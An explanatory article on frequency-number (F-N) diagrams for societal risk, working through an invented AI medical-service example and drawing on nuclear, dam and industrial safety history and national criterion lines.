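# Frequency-number diagrams for AI risk, and the non-fatal and diffuse harms they leave out

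## What does a frequency-number diagram show, and how is one drawn?

A frequency-number diagram, or F-N diagram, shows how often an activity causes fatal accidents of different sizes. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F(N), the number of events per year that kill at least N people. The line through these values, called the F-N curve, can fall or stay level from left to right but never rise, because any event that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works, dams and flood defences use the diagram to judge accidents that are rare but could kill many people at once. They usually add a criterion line, above which they treat the risk as unacceptable or in need of reduction.

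The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Societal Risk Curve* (2007), part of a study of disinfection facilities at a sewage works, is a typical example. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, from 1 to 10,000, and the vertical axis shows frequency, from one in a billion per year to one in a hundred per year. There are six curves for separate accidents and one for their total, and the background is labelled "unacceptable", "ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable) and "acceptable".

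F-N diagrams for AI are so far mostly a proposal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) presents them as one way to display a risk threshold, which is a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers still mostly use capability thresholds, which are stated in terms of what a model can do. One F-N diagram could show both a single death from bad medical advice and a man-made epidemic. It would omit financial loss, psychological harm and loss of control over AI systems unless they also killed people.

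### Events, frequencies and two kinds of risk

An event on an F-N diagram is one occurrence with one death toll, so the diagram depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a single occurrence. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) points out that more than 100 people may die on American roads on a given day. Most people hear of none of these crashes, while an airliner crash with the same toll is international news. On an F-N diagram, the road deaths are a hundred or so events at the far left, and the air crash is one event at N = 100. Analysts sometimes have to decide whether linked occurrences count as one event. Pattenden (2011), in *Societal Risk Assessment*, calculated F-N curves for stores of military explosives, where one blast can set off another, and treated the whole chain as one event if the next explosion follows before people have had time to run.

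Frequency is the average number of times something happens per year, so an event expected once in 50 years has a frequency of 0.02. Lower-case f usually stands for the frequency of one scenario. Capital F stands for the exceedance frequency, which is how often per year events of at least a given size occur.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that the activity kills one given person. *Safety Standards*, from an engineering textbook by the Dutch university TU Delft, calculates it as the probability of an accident multiplied by the probability that the person dies in it. Dam agencies usually calculate it for the most exposed person, such as someone who lives just below the dam. Societal risk concerns single events that kill many people. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defined it as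 the relationship between frequency and the number of people who suffer a specified level of harm. That definition would allow a curve of injuries, but in practice the harm counted is nearly always death.

Societal risk can grow while individual risk stays the same. The TU Delft textbook illustrates this with a hypothetical car whose technical fault causes one death per 100,000 cars per year. The fault kills 0.01 people a year if there are 1,000 cars on the road and 100 if there are 10 million, but the risk to each driver is the same. If the deaths come one at a time, the F-N diagram for the 10 million cars has F(1) equal to 100 and F(2) equal to zero. Expected deaths, the average number of deaths per year, have grown, but a disaster that kills many people at once has not become more likely. A complete account therefore needs individual risk, expected deaths and the curve, because a low value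 for one does not guarantee low values for the others.

### From a list of scenarios to a curve

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each row of the resulting list holds a scenario, its likelihood and its damage. The rows must not overlap, or the same accident would count twice. The analyst then sorts the list by damage and keeps a running total of the likelihoods, starting from the most damaging row.

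The example in the table uses invented numbers for an imaginary AI service that gives medical advice, helps to run hospitals and ambulance centres, and is open to the public. Its analysts have listed five fatal scenarios.

| Invented scenario | Frequency per year, f | Deaths, N | F(N) | f × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong drug dose | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62101 | 0.5 |
| B. Ambulances sent to the wrong place | 0.1 | 5 | 0.12101 | 0.5 |
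| C. Fault in hospital software | 0.02 | 40 | 0.02101 | 0.8 |
| D. Attacker uses the service to cause a toxic release | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.00101 | 2 |
| E. Attacker uses the service to start an epidemic | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |

F(N) is the sum of f over all scenarios that kill N or more people, so its column can be filled in from the bottom row up. Only scenario E kills a million people, so F(1,000,000) is 0.00001. Scenarios D and E both kill at least 2,000, so F(2,000) is 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00101. Adding C gives 0.02101 at 40 deaths, adding B gives 0.12101 at 5, and adding A gives 0.62101 at 1. The service therefore causes a fatal event about every 1.6 years, and one with at least 40 deaths about every 48 years.

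The curve is flat between the listed tolls. No scenario kills between 41 and 1,999 people, so F(41), F(500) and F(2,000) are all 0.00101, and the plot is a staircase that goes down to the right. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that each row of such a list is a category. In their example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. They therefore treated the staircase as an approximation and drew a smooth curve through it.

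Both axes are normally logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary horizontal axis a metre long and ending at a million deaths, scenarios A to D would all sit within two millimetres of the left end, too close together to read. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so years without any deaths do not appear. Kaplan and Garrick noted that on such a plot the curve flattens on the left at the likelihood of any damage at all and falls steeply on the right towards the largest possible damage.

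Real scenarios seldom have a fixed death toll, so analysts spread each scenario's frequency over many values of N, as in Pattenden's method for explosions. The analyst uses each nearby person's probability of dying to calculate the probability of every possible number of deaths, then multiplies those probabilities by the explosion's frequency. The analyst does this for each explosion and each period of the day or week, weights each period by its share of the year, and adds the results together.

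The calculated frequency of deaths depends on when people are present as well as for how long. Pattenden's fictional site has 20 workers present by day and 100 neighbours present mostly at night, and its one storehouse is far more dangerous by day, when people are processing explosives there. An older shortcut used only the fraction of time each group spends in the area. The fractions were right, but the shortcut did not account for most neighbours being away during the dangerous hours, so it overestimated the frequency of deaths among them.

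Critics of a well-known American study of reactor safety complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. In response, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row called "other". The analyst estimates its likelihood from whatever evidence exists, including the fact that none of the missing scenarios has happened yet. This at least quantifies the gap. If the other rows are right, leaving out a scenario can only make the F-N curve too low.

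### Expected deaths as the area under the curve

Multiplying each frequency by its death toll and adding the results gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 2 + 10 = 13.8 expected deaths a year for the invented service. Adding up F(N), the height of the curve, for every whole number N from 1 to a million gives the same figure. Because the curve is a staircase, this takes only five multiplications.

| Values of N | How many values | F(N) | Product |
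|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62101 | 0.62101 |
| 2 to 5 | 4 | 0.12101 | 0.48404 |
| 6 to 40 | 35 | 0.02101 | 0.73535 |
| 41 to 2,000 | 1,960 | 0.00101 | 1.97960 |
| 2,001 to 1,000,000 | 998,000 | 0.00001 | 9.98000 |
| Sum | | | 13.80000 |

The two sums agree because an event with 40 deaths counts once in each of F(1), F(2), and so on up to F(40), so it enters the total 40 times, once for each person killed. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* describes expected deaths as the area under the F-N curve. Its example has two accidents, one with 10 deaths and a probability of 0.01 a year, and the other with 100 deaths and a probability of 0.001 a year. Each contributes 0.1, so the area is 0.2 deaths a year.

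The area under the curve is hard to judge by eye on logarithmic axes, as London Reconnections' *Farmer's diagram, or F-N curve* warns. In the invented example, the last stretch, beyond 2,000 deaths, runs along the bottom of the chart and looks negligible, but it contains 9.98 of the total area of 13.8. Scenario E, which the analysts expect once in 100,000 years, supplies 10 of the 13.8 expected deaths per year, so in nearly every year the service would kill far fewer people than its average.

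This is also why the average cannot replace the curve. Ten accidents a year with one death each would give the same 10 expected deaths as scenario E. Kaplan and Garrick therefore objected to the common definition of risk as probability "times" consequence, and preferred probability "and" consequence.

### Frequency and probability

F(1) in the example is 0.62, which means an average of 0.62 fatal events a year. The probability of at least one fatal event in a given year is lower than 62%, because some years will have two or three. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, that probability is 1 − e^(−F), where e is about 2.718. For F = 0.62101, it is 46%. Unlike a probability, a frequency can exceed 1. At two events a year, the formula gives a probability of 86%.

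For rare events, the distinction between frequency and probability hardly matters. F(40) = 0.02101 corresponds to a probability of 2.08%, and at F(2,000) the two agree to within a tenth of one per cent. This is why many engineering texts, including TU Delft's textbook, plot probabilities but still call the result an F-N curve. In the TU Delft textbook, the F comes from the usual symbol for a cumulative probability distribution, although the curve plots the complement, the probability of exceeding a value.

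Frequencies can be added exactly, but adding probabilities gives only an approximation. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) usually add the failure probabilities of a dam's separate weaknesses, and acknowledge that this counts some of the overlap twice, since more than one weakness could take effect in the same year. The error is slight when the probabilities are small. The assumption of independence needs more care, because if one software fault can cause several accidents in quick succession, the chance of a year with at least one accident is lower than the formula gives for the same average frequency.

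### The f-N chart

Some agencies plot f instead of F. The axes of an f-N chart look the same, but each scenario is a separate point at its own frequency and death toll, and the frequencies are not added together. In the invented example, scenario C sits at 0.02 on an f-N chart, while the F-N curve passes 40 deaths at 0.02101. The gap is small here because larger events are much rarer, but it can be large. Suppose the analysts split scenario C into ten kinds of software fault, each with 40 deaths and a frequency of 0.002. The f-N chart would then show ten points instead of one, each at a tenth of the original frequency, so the service might seem safer even though the F-N curve does not change.

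O'Donnell's comparison of the options for British planners describes separate f-N points as the most informative but hard to apply sensible criteria to, and the F-N curve as the generally accepted way to present societal risk. Readers can also use the curve to find out whether frequent small accidents or rare large ones account for most of the expected deaths.

The US Bureau of Reclamation uses only f-N charts, which it found easier for decision makers to understand, while the US Army Corps of Engineers adds the F-N curve for the extra information. A case worked through by the bureau shows the difference. A dam can fail in three ways, which the analysis divides into 12 branches with death tolls from 15 to 225. The f-N chart has one point for each way of failing, placed at its average toll. The first point is at 43 deaths, although each branch of that failure kills either 34 or 225 people.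 The F-N curve shows the 225-death toll, with a frequency of 0.0000142 a year, and rises in steps to 0.00041 a year at 15 deaths.

By 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation had stopped calculating an average toll for a dam as a whole, because a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner", but it still saw nothing unique in the F-N format. That view may be fair for dams, where the branches of one failure often have similar tolls. The tolls for the invented AI service are so far apart that an average is misleading. Its average fatal event kills 22 people, which matches none of the five scenarios, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that a million deaths are possible.

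### Curves from records and curves from models

An F-N curve can summarise what has happened or what an analyst thinks could happen, and the two kinds of curve look alike. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses accident data from 1967 to 2001 to draw curves for rail, road and air. The frequency for each N is the number of accidents with at least N deaths, divided by the number of years. Pattenden's curves show what could happen and are based on calculated frequencies and effects.

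In 35 years of data, a single accident gives a frequency of 1/35, or about 0.03 a year, so a diagram drawn from that record cannot show rarer events at their true frequency. If the invented service ran unchanged for 35 years, there is about a 97% chance that its record would contain no event with 2,000 or more deaths. Scenarios A, B and C alone would then give an average of about 1.8 deaths a year, compared with 13.8 for the full list.

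Models can err the other way, by overestimating risk. Evans, of Imperial College London, compared estimates from British train accidents with those of the rail industry's own Safety Risk Model. Both showed deaths per year falling over the long term, but the model's estimates were consistently higher. That difference alone does not show which is more accurate, because a model may include disasters that have not happened yet, or it may be too cautious. O'Donnell says that HSE's assessments for land-use planning aim for a "cautious best estimate".

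### Uncertainty as a band of curves

A single F-N curve covers a range of outcomes, from one death to a million. This range shows how accidents vary in size, not how uncertain the analyst is about the numbers behind the curve, and the Bureau of Reclamation warns against confusing the two. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) makes the same distinction for floods, using the frequency curve to represent natural variability and the error bounds around it to represent limited knowledge.

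Kaplan and Garrick concluded that expressing a risk takes a whole family of curves. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst can then assign different probabilities to different sets of frequencies, and each set gives its own curve. In practice, a computer picks thousands of sets at random from the ranges the analyst thinks plausible. At each N, it marks, for example, the values that 5% and 95% of the curves stay below, and the band is the space between these marks.

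Suppose that in the invented example only scenario E's frequency is uncertain, and that it could be ten times lower or higher. The curves almost coincide on the left, where F(1) moves only from 0.6210 to 0.6211. At a million deaths they differ by a factor of 100, from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Expected deaths range from 4.8 to 103.8 a year. The average can therefore depend mostly on one uncertain frequency at the far right of the diagram, even when changing that frequency barely moves most of the curve.

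The Bureau of Reclamation used to compute its uncertainty bands by separately adding up the low estimates and the high estimates for each way a dam could fail. It stopped partly because the sum of several 95th percentiles is not generally the 95th percentile of the sum, and partly because staff treated the computed bands as objective science and hesitated to change them even when they did not match what the team knew. Most of the inputs are expert judgements. The bureau thinks that, for dams, errors in these by a factor of two or three should have little practical effect on decisions, because the numbers are only one part of the case for action.

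### How a risk matrix differs

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead, and Koessler and colleagues compare the two. A matrix is a grid with likelihood along one edge and severity along the other. The labels may be words such as "likely" and "severe", or ranges of numbers. The analyst puts each scenario in a cell, whose colour gives its rating. A matrix is quick to use, and it works even when nobody can defend an exact frequency, which is an advantage in assessing AI risk.

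The drawback is that a matrix generally does not add up several possible events, as TU Delft observes. The five scenarios of the invented service would fill five cells, but the grid would not show the frequency of events with at least 40 deaths, or the 13.8 expected deaths. The rating also depends on how finely the analyst divides the list. If each row covers a factor of ten in likelihood, splitting the hospital fault into ten equally likely variants moves each one down a row, perhaps into a milder colour, without making the hospitals any safer.

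The cells are also coarse. Koessler and colleagues mention ranges such as 1–5% and 10,000–100,000 deaths. A cell covering those ranges would give the same rating to a scenario with 100 expected deaths and one with 5,000.

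## Why does the horizontal axis count deaths?

The horizontal axis counts deaths by a convention that grew out of nuclear safety work in the 1960s and 1970s. The method doesn't require it, and one of the most quoted early diagrams measured something other than deaths. Kaplan and Garrick sorted their scenarios by "damage", and an analyst can draw the same kind of curve for anything that has a size, such as litres spilled, people injured or dollars lost.

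### Farmer's line and the size of a release

Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), describe a paper that the British reactor-safety specialist F. R. Farmer gave in 1967 at an international symposium on where to build reactors. Farmer wanted engineers to estimate how often each possible accident would happen and compare the estimate with a limit line on a graph. The vertical axis was frequency, and the horizontal axis was the amount of iodine-131 released, in curies, a unit of radioactivity. Iodine-131 is a volatile fission product and one of the most important in reactor accidents.

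On logarithmic axes the line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. Its contribution to the average, frequency multiplied by size, therefore had to be about a third as large, which made Farmer's line stricter about large accidents than an average would be. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which lets accidents of every size contribute equally.

Farmer did propose a limit of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year, but it was separate from the line. Converting curies to deaths takes a further calculation for each site, because the same release harms far more people near a city than in empty country. An axis in curies avoids that calculation, but nobody can compare curies with the harm from a burst dam or a plane crash. Griesmeyer and Okrent say more generally that criteria stated as effects, such as deaths or property damage,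 are easier to relate to a common policy on technological risk but may be harder to apply.

A release can also represent several harms at once. Beattie (1975) assumed that reactors could meet Farmer's line, worked out what the permitted releases would do to the population, and picked two risks as the most important to study: death from radiation-induced cancer, and the loss of a community's productive capacity if its property were contaminated. Both result from the release, so a limit in curies restrains both, while a limit on deaths leaves out the lost productive capacity.

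Other proposals of the time used other measures. Adams and Stone, of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, argued at the same symposium as Farmer for limiting only the risk to an individual. They thought a criterion based on total casualties would be useless for choosing sites, because the uncertainty about the release was far greater than any difference between sites. A 1978 Canadian proposal limited how often a nearby resident could receive a given dose of radiation. A 1977 British proposal on the strength of buildings used the number of injuries expected in a collapse.

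### The seven curves of the Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published estimates of what the worst reactor accident could do, without a realistic estimate of its probability. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts what followed. A 1965 update, which the commission did not publish, found even larger consequences. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the commission refused but promised a new study. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Its critics, as mentioned earlier, complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete.

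Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work. American commercial reactors had never had an accident with a significant release, so his team had to calculate the risk. The technical appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Calculation of Reactor Accident Consequences* (1975), describes the method. The team combined 15 categories of release, 90 weather samples from each of six groups of sites, and 16 directions the wind might carry the radioactive cloud, which made about 130,000 hypothetical accidents. The model calculated several kinds of harm for these accidents. The team then ranked the accidents separately by each kind of harm to produce an exceedance curve for each kind.

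There were seven kinds of harm: early deaths (those within about a year), early illness, later deaths from cancer, thyroid illness, genetic effects, property damage and contaminated land. The table gives some of the results for one reactor. Each figure is the level that an accident would exceed with the probability on the left. A row does not describe one accident, because the accident with the most deaths need not be the one that contaminates the most land.

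| Chance per reactor per year | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Later cancer deaths per year | Property damage | Area people must leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | under 1 | 300 | 170 | $0.9 billion | 130 square miles |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 | $3 billion | 250 square miles |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 | $8 billion | 290 square miles |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 | $14 billion | 290 square miles |

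At a probability of one in a million, the curve for early deaths is below one death, while every other column shows serious harm. The team expected cancer deaths to continue at roughly the listed rate from 10 to 40 years after the accident, so 170 a year comes to about 5,000 in total.

The averages differ even more. For 100 reactors, the team expected 0.003 early deaths per year of operation. It also expected each year of operation to cause 0.07 cancer deaths a year for about 30 years, or about two in total. Counting only early deaths therefore left out nearly all the deaths the team predicted.

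### Which curves the public saw

The study's summary had three graphs. Two compared early deaths from 100 reactors with deaths from other man-made accidents and from natural disasters, and the third compared property damage. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. An accident causing at least 1,000 early deaths at one of the 100 reactors had about a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, as did a meteor killing that many people in an American city.

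Illness, later cancers and contaminated land appeared in the summary's text and smaller tables, but not in its graphs. According to a footnote, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no data on injuries or long-term illness from fires, explosions, dam failures and other non-nuclear hazards, so it could not compare those harms with the nuclear ones. The graphs were meant for comparison, and early deaths were a harm the Commission could compare.

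In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall told the commission that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. A review panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis reported the next year. According to Bartel, the panel praised the methods but found that the summary overstated what they could support, and that the team had underestimated the uncertainties. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary, partly because it did not "adequately indicate the full extent of the consequences of reactor accidents". This criticism applied to the whole summary, not specifically to the choice of graphs, but someone who looked only at the graphs would not have known that the study predicted any cancers.

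### The case for counting deaths

The study's comparisons with other hazards show why deaths are convenient to count. Rasmussen's team needed old records, and these covered deaths better than damage. The team had death tolls for major tornadoes back to 1925 but could not find detailed damage figures for each one, so it drew no damage curve for tornadoes. For meteorites it had only an estimate of deaths, so it assumed the same ratio of damage to deaths as in earthquakes.

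Deaths are also easier to compare across decades than dollar losses. The team's curve for hurricane deaths used records from 1900 to 1972, but its curve for hurricane damage used only the last 21 years, because the amount and value of property in the path of hurricanes had risen so much. The earthquake records have the same problem. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 killed about 750 people and did $400 million of damage. The much weaker San Fernando earthquake of 1971 killed 58 but did $480 million of damage, which makes it the larger disaster when measured in dollars.

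Death tolls need some adjustment too. The team raised its curve for earthquake deaths because more people now lived in the danger areas. It also thought better forecasts and communications had made a repeat of the 1900 Galveston hurricane, which killed 6,000, much less likely. But these adjustments correct an agreed count, while with illness the analyst first has to decide what to count. The team defined early illness as needing medical attention soon after the accident, and a stricter or looser definition would have moved the whole curve.

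A different difficulty with later cancers is that nobody could identify the victims. The worst accident in the study would cause 1,500 additional cancer deaths a year among about 10 million people, who would normally have 17,000. The team thought this 9% increase would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation. Thyroid nodules, which are usually treatable, would be easier to detect because the accident would roughly double their number. An early death from radiation sickness is hard to dispute afterwards because it can be counted and attributed to the accident.

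A single scale for all harms would also require an exchange rate between, say, a cancer and a square mile of farmland. Griesmeyer and Okrent warn that such conversions often rest on weak, poorly stated assumptions, which let in bias, intended or not. A count of deaths requires no exchange rate, but it gives every other harm a value of zero.

These advantages apply mainly to deaths that have already happened. Predicted deaths are as open to dispute as any other prediction, and the Lewis panel argued that the study's optimistic assumptions about evacuation could have made its death tolls too low. Rasmussen's team gave its early-death tolls an error range of one-quarter to four times the estimate. The range for property damage was slightly narrower, at one-fifth to twice the estimate. Counting deaths therefore made the nuclear curve easier to compare with other curves, but it didn't make the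 estimate more certain.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the commission withdrew its endorsement, a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost its cooling water through the valve, and part of the core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation, and Griesmeyer and Okrent mention an estimate of one extra cancer death. Even so, Bartel calls the accident a major turning point for the nuclear industry, in the United States and abroad.

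The study had considered this kind of accident. According to Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, it was the first to show that small losses of coolant mattered much more than people had thought. It also predicted that most core melts would kill hardly anyone. It put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected only about one melt in 170 to cause more than ten early deaths. The typical core melt therefore does not appear on a diagram of early deaths. The property curve would have been little better, because it left out damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity.

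A common way to give disasters extra weight is to model an accident's impact on society as N^α, where N is the number of deaths. If α is 1, one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as 100 accidents with one death each. If α is 2, it is 100 times as bad. Farmer's slope of −1.5 has the same effect as setting α at 1.5, with curies in place of deaths. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew on several empirical studies to argue that there is not enough justification for modeling this impact with any function of N. Part of their reason was that accidents are signals from which people judge what may happen next. If people conclude that the technology is less safe than they had believed, the effects can be out of all proportion to the harm done so far.

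Three Mile Island shows why no choice of α can solve this, since raising a death toll of zero or one to any positive power leaves it unchanged. More generally, any function of N gives the same result for all accidents with the same death toll, so it cannot distinguish Three Mile Island from a forgotten industrial accident. Griesmeyer and Okrent raised a similar concern from an engineering perspective, suggesting that safety criteria might need to cover accidents of the nature and size of Three Mile Island. They noted that a small dose of radiation can cause trauma far greater than the statistical risk would suggest.

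Defenders of the death count can reply that a narrow measure is at least clear. Griesmeyer and Okrent wanted criteria whose logic both engineers and the public could easily follow, with a straightforward way to show that a plant meets them. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a plant meets a limit on public alarm. Griesmeyer and Okrent also cite research by Otway, which found that opposition to nuclear power had social and psychological causes that safer reactors would probably not remove. If the horizontal axis measured public reaction, the curve could shift with public opinion even when the reactor hadn't changed, and making a reactor much safer might not move it.

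This is a good argument against putting public reaction on the axis, but a weaker one for publishing only the curve for deaths. Readers can easily mistake a clear measure of one harm for a measure of all of them, as the reception of the 1975 summary showed. Most of the harms left out of the graphs were physical or financial, and Rasmussen's team had already drawn curves for them. The property curve was similar to the frequency-money curves used today. Even so, national regulators came to draw most of their criterion lines for deaths.

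One problem with separate curves is that they can move in opposite directions. The study assumed that people could go on living in places where they would receive up to 25 rem of radiation over 30 years. Raising that limit to 50 rem would cut the contaminated area to a quarter but add about 10% to the later cancers and genetic effects. Lowering it to 10 rem would make the area two and a half times larger and prevent about 10% of the cancers. Someone has to decide how much land is worth giving up to prevent a cancer, and the curves don't provide that answer. A diagram of early deaths would look almost the same under all three limits, so it wouldn't show readers that there was a decision to make.

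## How does a line on the diagram separate tolerable from intolerable risk?

A criterion line sets a maximum frequency for every death toll. The analyst draws the activity's F-N curve on the same diagram, and if the curve rises above the line at any value of N, the activity fails. Most criterion lines are straight on logarithmic axes and follow a formula that TU Delft gives in its textbook:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

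C is the height of the line at N = 1, which is the highest permitted frequency of events with at least one death. The exponent α sets how steeply the line falls. If C is 0.01 per year and α is 1, events with at least ten deaths may happen at most once in 1,000 years, and events with at least 100 deaths at most once in 10,000 years. If α is 2, the limits are once in 10,000 years and once in a million years.

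TU Delft calls a line with α = 1 risk-neutral and a line with α = 2 risk-averse. The names fit best when an activity has only one possible accident. With α = 1, as in the British papers that followed Farmer's, the tolerable number of expected deaths is the same whatever the accident's size. With α = 2, the tolerable number of expected deaths is a tenth as large for an accident that kills ten times as many people.

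Many lines also have cut-offs. A vertical cut-off ends the line at a chosen death toll, and a regulator may decide that anything larger is unacceptable at any frequency. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) says that some consequences are too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". A horizontal cut-off stops the line from falling below a chosen frequency.

The number of deaths a line permits depends on the cut-off, the largest death toll the curve includes. A curve that follows a line with α = 1 has expected annual deaths of C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grow without limit as the cut-off rises. With C = 0.01, expected deaths are 0.052 a year if the curve stops at 100 deaths and 0.075 if it stops at 1,000. Each further factor of ten adds about 0.023, which matters if someone extends the line to millions of deaths. With α = 2, expected deaths never exceed about 1.65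 × C a year, whatever the cut-off.

### The Dutch and British lines

The Dutch line for an industrial installation has C = 0.001 and α = 2, and it starts at ten deaths. The line allows an accident with at least ten deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with at least 100 deaths at most once in 10 million years. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, a Dutch guide to changes in safety policy, calls the line an orientation value, which is not a hard legal limit. According to TU Delft, local authorities have to give reasons for allowing a plant to exceed the line and also have to justify the risk from a plant that stays below it.

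The British scheme began with a single point. In the 1970s and 1980s, Parliament discussed reports on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE used that judgement to propose that an accident with 50 or more deaths at one major site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular for inspectors of major chemical sites, put this point on a line with α = 1. Since 50 divided by 5,000 is 0.01, the line is 0.01/N. The circular set a lower boundary a hundred times lower, at about 0.0001/N.

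These two lines divide the diagram into three regions. Above the upper line, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Below the lower line, the risk is broadly acceptable and HSE would not usually ask for further steps to reduce it. Between the lines, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The general approach goes back to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

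Under ALARP, an operator has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done so. It must adopt a reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's circular valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that costs of up to ten times the benefit might be proportionate where the risk is high. For example, a safety valve that prevents 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years prevents 0.2 deaths, which is worth £330,000. Near the upper line, the operator might have to fit the valve even if it cost £3.3 million.

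An operator whose risk falls between the two lines still has to look for improvements. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, calls it a common misconception that any such risk is already ALARP. The cost test can give some extra weight to disasters even when the line itself does not, since HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* asks for judgements about disproportion to reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Koessler and colleagues cite critics who consider ALARP vague and think it can stifle innovation.

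### How much the lines differ

A review by the classification and consulting company DNV GL (2015) lists criteria from several industries. The table shows some of the upper limits from that review, along with the British line from HSE's circular.

| Activity | Upper line | At least 10 deaths | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road tunnels, Italy | 0.1/N | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
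| Road tunnels, Denmark | 0.4/N² | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Major industrial sites, Britain | 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Industrial plants, Hong Kong | 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Industrial plants, Flanders | 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Industrial plants, Netherlands | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

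At 1,000 deaths, the British line for an industrial site allows a frequency 10,000 times higher than the Dutch line does. Lewis thought the Dutch line was restrictive enough to call its merits into question. However, the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes an earlier Danish proposal that was 10 to 100 times stricter than the Dutch and Flemish lines.

DNV GL expects differences between industries because some activities are more useful to society than others. That may explain why a tunnel has a more lenient line than a chemical plant, but it doesn't easily explain why a plant in Flanders is allowed to have serious accidents ten times as often as one across the border in the Netherlands. Some of the variation probably comes from how people chose the lines. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (2012) reports that the British gas engineers'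 institution IGEM plotted the risk from existing gas pipelines and drew a "broadly acceptable" line above all the data, because society already tolerated the network. The existing risk at Canvey Island was also used as a reference. This method gives a realistic limit, but people may tolerate an existing risk because they don't know about it or because removing it would be expensive.

F-N charts are also the most widely used criteria among dam-safety authorities that explicitly consider risk, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal. Those authorities can't use a line drawn for chemical works unchanged, because HSE warns that its own criteria may not be valid for a burst dam.

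### Should large accidents count for more?

The Danish EPA gives two arguments for a steep line. A large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, which lowers each victim's chance of survival. It can also kill so many people in one neighbourhood or workplace that the community cannot cope. The agency accepts that nobody can quantify these effects and that no specific argument supports a slope of exactly 2. It suggests that a slope of 1 could suit accidents with up to about five deaths, and that a slope steeper than 2 could suit those with more than 500 to 1,000 deaths.

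The emergency-services argument is weaker than it looks, because a good analyst will already have included any deaths caused by overloaded hospitals in N, and a steeper line would count them twice. Harm to a community is additional to the deaths, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Lewis derives the line's slope from a commercial judgement. In the example, a company thinks it might not survive if accidents with at least 10 deaths happened more than once in 10 years across all its sites, or accidents with at least 100 deaths more than once in 300 years. A line through those two points has a slope of about 1.5. The judgement is clear, but it concerns the company's survival, so a government would need a different one.

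The most common argument for aversion to large accidents is public opinion, since many people believe that one accident with 100 deaths causes more concern than 100 accidents with one death each. But DNV GL cites surveys, reported by Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board in 2006, in which the public did not support giving more weight to rare accidents with many deaths once researchers removed the effects of other factors, such as blame and lack of control. HSE's circular also said that research had cast doubt on mathematical aversion to large accidents, and told inspectors to prefer expected deaths as a guide.

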